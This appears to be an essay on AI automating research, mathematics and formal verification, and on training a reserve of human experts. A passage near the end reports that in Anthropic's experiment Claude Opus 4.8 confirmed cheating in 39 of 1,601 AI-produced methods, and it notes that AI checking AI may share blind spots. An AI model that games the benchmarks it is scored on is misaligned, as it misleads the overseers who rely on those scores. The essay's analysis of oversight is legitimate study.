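In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65 per cent on an automated safety audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The audit covered only the ten failures, so it doesn't show that the two versions were almost equally safe.

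People still had to choose the failures and decide how to measure them. Chen and colleagues point out that some dangerous behaviour has no benchmark because it is new or was too minor in weaker models, so the agents have no score to improve. A reserve is partly meant for these problems.

### Research without a score

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse when given a research question instead of a benchmark. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave it the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model no longer resemble the data it was designed for.

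The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and a computing budget. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' two papers as they would conference submissions. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines without help. This surprised the project's collaborators. Nine of the 11 had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

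The failures were in judgement. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly added caveats to their claims when they should have redesigned the experiments. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

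Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. But the agents' own reviewers never accepted the papers either, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when it was run on one of the questions.

Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, which may do better. For now, a junior researcher who is good at carrying out other people's ideas looks easier to replace than one who can tell when an idea has failed.

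### Seven hundred manuscripts

Mathematics should be easier for AI than open-ended research, because a proof is either valid or not. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave an unreleased model, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). That is roughly one family for every 11 problems. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

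The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI told Scientific American nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating this claim as unverified until others can use the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

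About 42 per cent of the main results in the October release came with a Lean version that a computer could check, so people would have to check most of them. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes a far smaller release in August, of ten results, all of which its model had formalised.

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the unchecked proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

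Mathematicians also can't rely on a computer to determine which results deserve their attention. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area, number theory, and found seven of interest and only one verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). An expert who needed a week for each of the 719 remaining manuscripts and worked 45 weeks a year would take 16 years to read them all.

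A proof that passes a computer check can still need a human reader. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that, according to OpenAI, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

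A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof differed from the one in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Anyone who relied on the Lean check would have trusted the paper's argument more than the check justified.

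### Cheap proofs and difficult specifications

In software, a correct proof can also be useless if it proves the wrong property. Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that proofs would take less effort to produce. This problem matters more as that happens.

He argues that most developers don't verify their programs because the proofs would cost more than the bugs. Verifying the seL4 kernel took about half a person-day per line of code. At that rate, a program of 10,000 lines needs 5,000 person-days, or about $4.5 million if a person costs $200,000 a year and works 220 days. If the program's bugs are likely to cost $500,000, verifying it isn't worthwhile at that price, but it would be if AI cut the cost of the proof by 90 per cent, to about $450,000.

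Kleppmann thinks language models are well suited to writing proofs because a proof checker rejects any invalid attempt and the model can try again. He also expects AI to increase the need for proofs, since he would rather have a model prove that its code is correct than have people review the code.

AI has improved quickly at formal proofs since then. On the public leaderboard for Lean, the best system had solved 45 hard problems by the start of June 2026. By early September, the leading system, from the start-up Axiom, had solved 264, though the number of problems may also have grown. Axiom says its system has sometimes produced a complete, machine-checked proof of an open research problem in about 24 hours, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). Those problems are in mathematics, not software.

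Somebody must still write the specification. For a program that sorts a list of numbers, the specification has to require that the output be in ascending order and that it contain the same numbers as the input. The second requirement is easy to miss, but without it, a program that always returns an empty list would meet the specification.

Real software has many more requirements, and often nobody has written them down. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, by a formal-methods researcher, argues that an AI agent can't safely replace popular old programs with verified ones, because information about what the programs are meant to do is scattered across emails, bug reports and tweets. Even the people who operate a program may not know everything it does. The researcher doubts that AI can reliably recover this knowledge.

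Chlipala replies that the problem won't matter much in the long term. His example is replacing one piece of control software in a nuclear power plant. The engineers who designed it decades ago relied on experience that is hard to find today, so working out its requirements would be risky. But he expects that AI will be able to redesign the whole plant, with a simpler specification based on producing electricity safely. Requirements for the individual parts would then be internal details, and a proof about the whole plant would expose mistakes in them.

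The commenter who gave the example of a verified sandbox also thinks specifications are easy if engineers draw the boundaries in the right places. Engineers could make small changes to Linux, then prove that a sandbox inside it is secure and that Linux otherwise behaves almost exactly as before, without having to specify everything Linux should do. Such a proof would need a full machine-readable model of the hardware, and the commenter concedes that nobody has published one for any hardware in production use.

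The two sides are partly talking about different periods. Chlipala may be right about systems that AI designs from scratch, but hospitals and banks will run old software for years, and someone has to find out what they depend on before changing it. Even a short specification can also take a lot of expertise to get right. In his nuclear plant example, people would still have to work out what "safely" means, and it has to cover earthquakes, operator mistakes and waste.

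The effect on jobs depends on how much more verification people want once it costs less. Suppose a project needs two person-years to write and check the specification and 18 to write the proof. If AI takes over the proof, employers would need a tenth as many people for the same number of projects, or as many as before if the number of projects grew tenfold, with all of them working on specifications.

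### When people stop practising

Checking AI's work requires skills that people may lose by relying on AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this among doctors. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that highlights suspicious growths during bowel examinations. The doctors used it for some patients but not others.

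The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 examinations each. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the tool arrived and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards.

The study was not a randomised experiment, so the patients or working conditions may have changed. The doctors' workload, including examinations with AI, rose from 795 examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and tiredness could explain some of the drop. Three months is also a short time for experienced people to lose a skill. Spotting growths on a screen is very different from writing a specification, so the size of the drop can't be applied to research.

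The evidence that AI can stop beginners from learning is stronger. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. Students who used a standard chatbot scored 48 per cent better than the comparison group on mathematics practice problems, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints prepared by teachers largely avoided this harm.

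A training programme for AI safety could easily repeat the mistake, because trainees who use AI will produce better results during the programme. Mentors could ask them to write some proofs and design some experiments without AI, then test them a few months later to see what they can still do alone. Experienced members of a reserve would need similar practice.

### What mathematicians are doing

Some mathematicians are already reconsidering their careers. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, an academic writes that last year colleagues responded to talk of AI catastrophe with incredulous stares, while this year they also ask what they should do now. The academic has no good answer for them. Some colleagues fear that their life's work no longer matters. The academic has moved talk of AI to a separate part of a research group's chat server so that it doesn't drown out everything else.

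Another participant in the discussion calls this the most exciting time to be a mathematician, and says the big breakthroughs so far have come from strong professionals asking AI to prove important results. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, thinks AI has gone this year from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher. If he is right, knowing which results are important may not keep mathematicians' expertise valuable for long.

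Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that more than two dozen Fields medallists signed an open letter warning that the race to solve problems could undermine the purpose of mathematics. The Association for Human Mathematics has asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. A boycott would keep them independent of the company, but it might leave fewer qualified people to check its proofs.

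Mathematicians have written much less about whether AI should change doctoral admissions. Chicago and George Washington University cut their intake after threats to federal funding, so those decisions don't show that departments consider the training obsolete. Still, a department that admits nobody in 2027 will have almost no new graduates around 2033, when it will need them as teachers if the slower forecasts are right.

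### What a reserve should contain

AI lowers the value of skills whose results are easy to check, such as proving a precisely stated claim, coding a known method or trying variations to raise a score. Some human practice in these skills is still useful, but there is little reason to spend five years training someone mainly to write proofs by hand.

The ability to specify and check work becomes more valuable as AI produces far more of it. People who can choose problems well and abandon failed approaches should also be in demand, though their advantage could disappear within a few years if agents get better at this. Kleppmann thinks AI could also help write specifications by translating between formal and ordinary language.

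Independent judgement may keep its value longer. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed suspected cheating. It confirmed 39 cases among 1,601 methods, but that count leaves out any cheating it failed to recognise. If developers use AI to decide whether AI is safe, the same blind spot could affect both the work and the check. A person who can reach a conclusion without the model has a better chance of noticing what it missed, especially if they aren't paid by the company that sells it.

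AI tools also change how much time a reserve saves. In the simple growth model, a field grows by 25 per cent a year and employers need the work of 1,000 experts. The table compares a field of 20 experts with a reserve of 200 as AI lets each expert do more.

| Work per expert | Experts needed | Wait from 20 | Wait from 200 | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 1,000 | 17.5 years | 7.2 years | 10.3 |
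| 5 times as much | 200 | 10.3 years | None | 10.3 |
| 10 times as much | 100 | 7.2 years | None | 7.2 |
| 50 times as much | 20 | None | None | 0 |

If AI raises each expert's output up to fivefold, the reserve will save as much time as it does now. If output rises tenfold, a core of 100 people would do as well as one of 200, at half the cost. But if the amount of work to check grows as fast as each expert's output, employers will still need 1,000 people and the full reserve will keep its advantage.

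Lead times may also fall. If verification specialists no longer have to master writing proofs by hand, a computer scientist might learn to write and check specifications in a year or two. That would favour short courses for people with related skills over new doctorates and reduce the benefit of keeping a large group of specialists ready.

Judgement is harder to teach quickly, because researchers have usually developed it by doing the routine work that AI agents now do for $4 an hour. Employers who want only the results will choose the agents, so funders who want experts in ten years will have to pay some beginners to do the work themselves and learn to recognise when an agent has done it badly.
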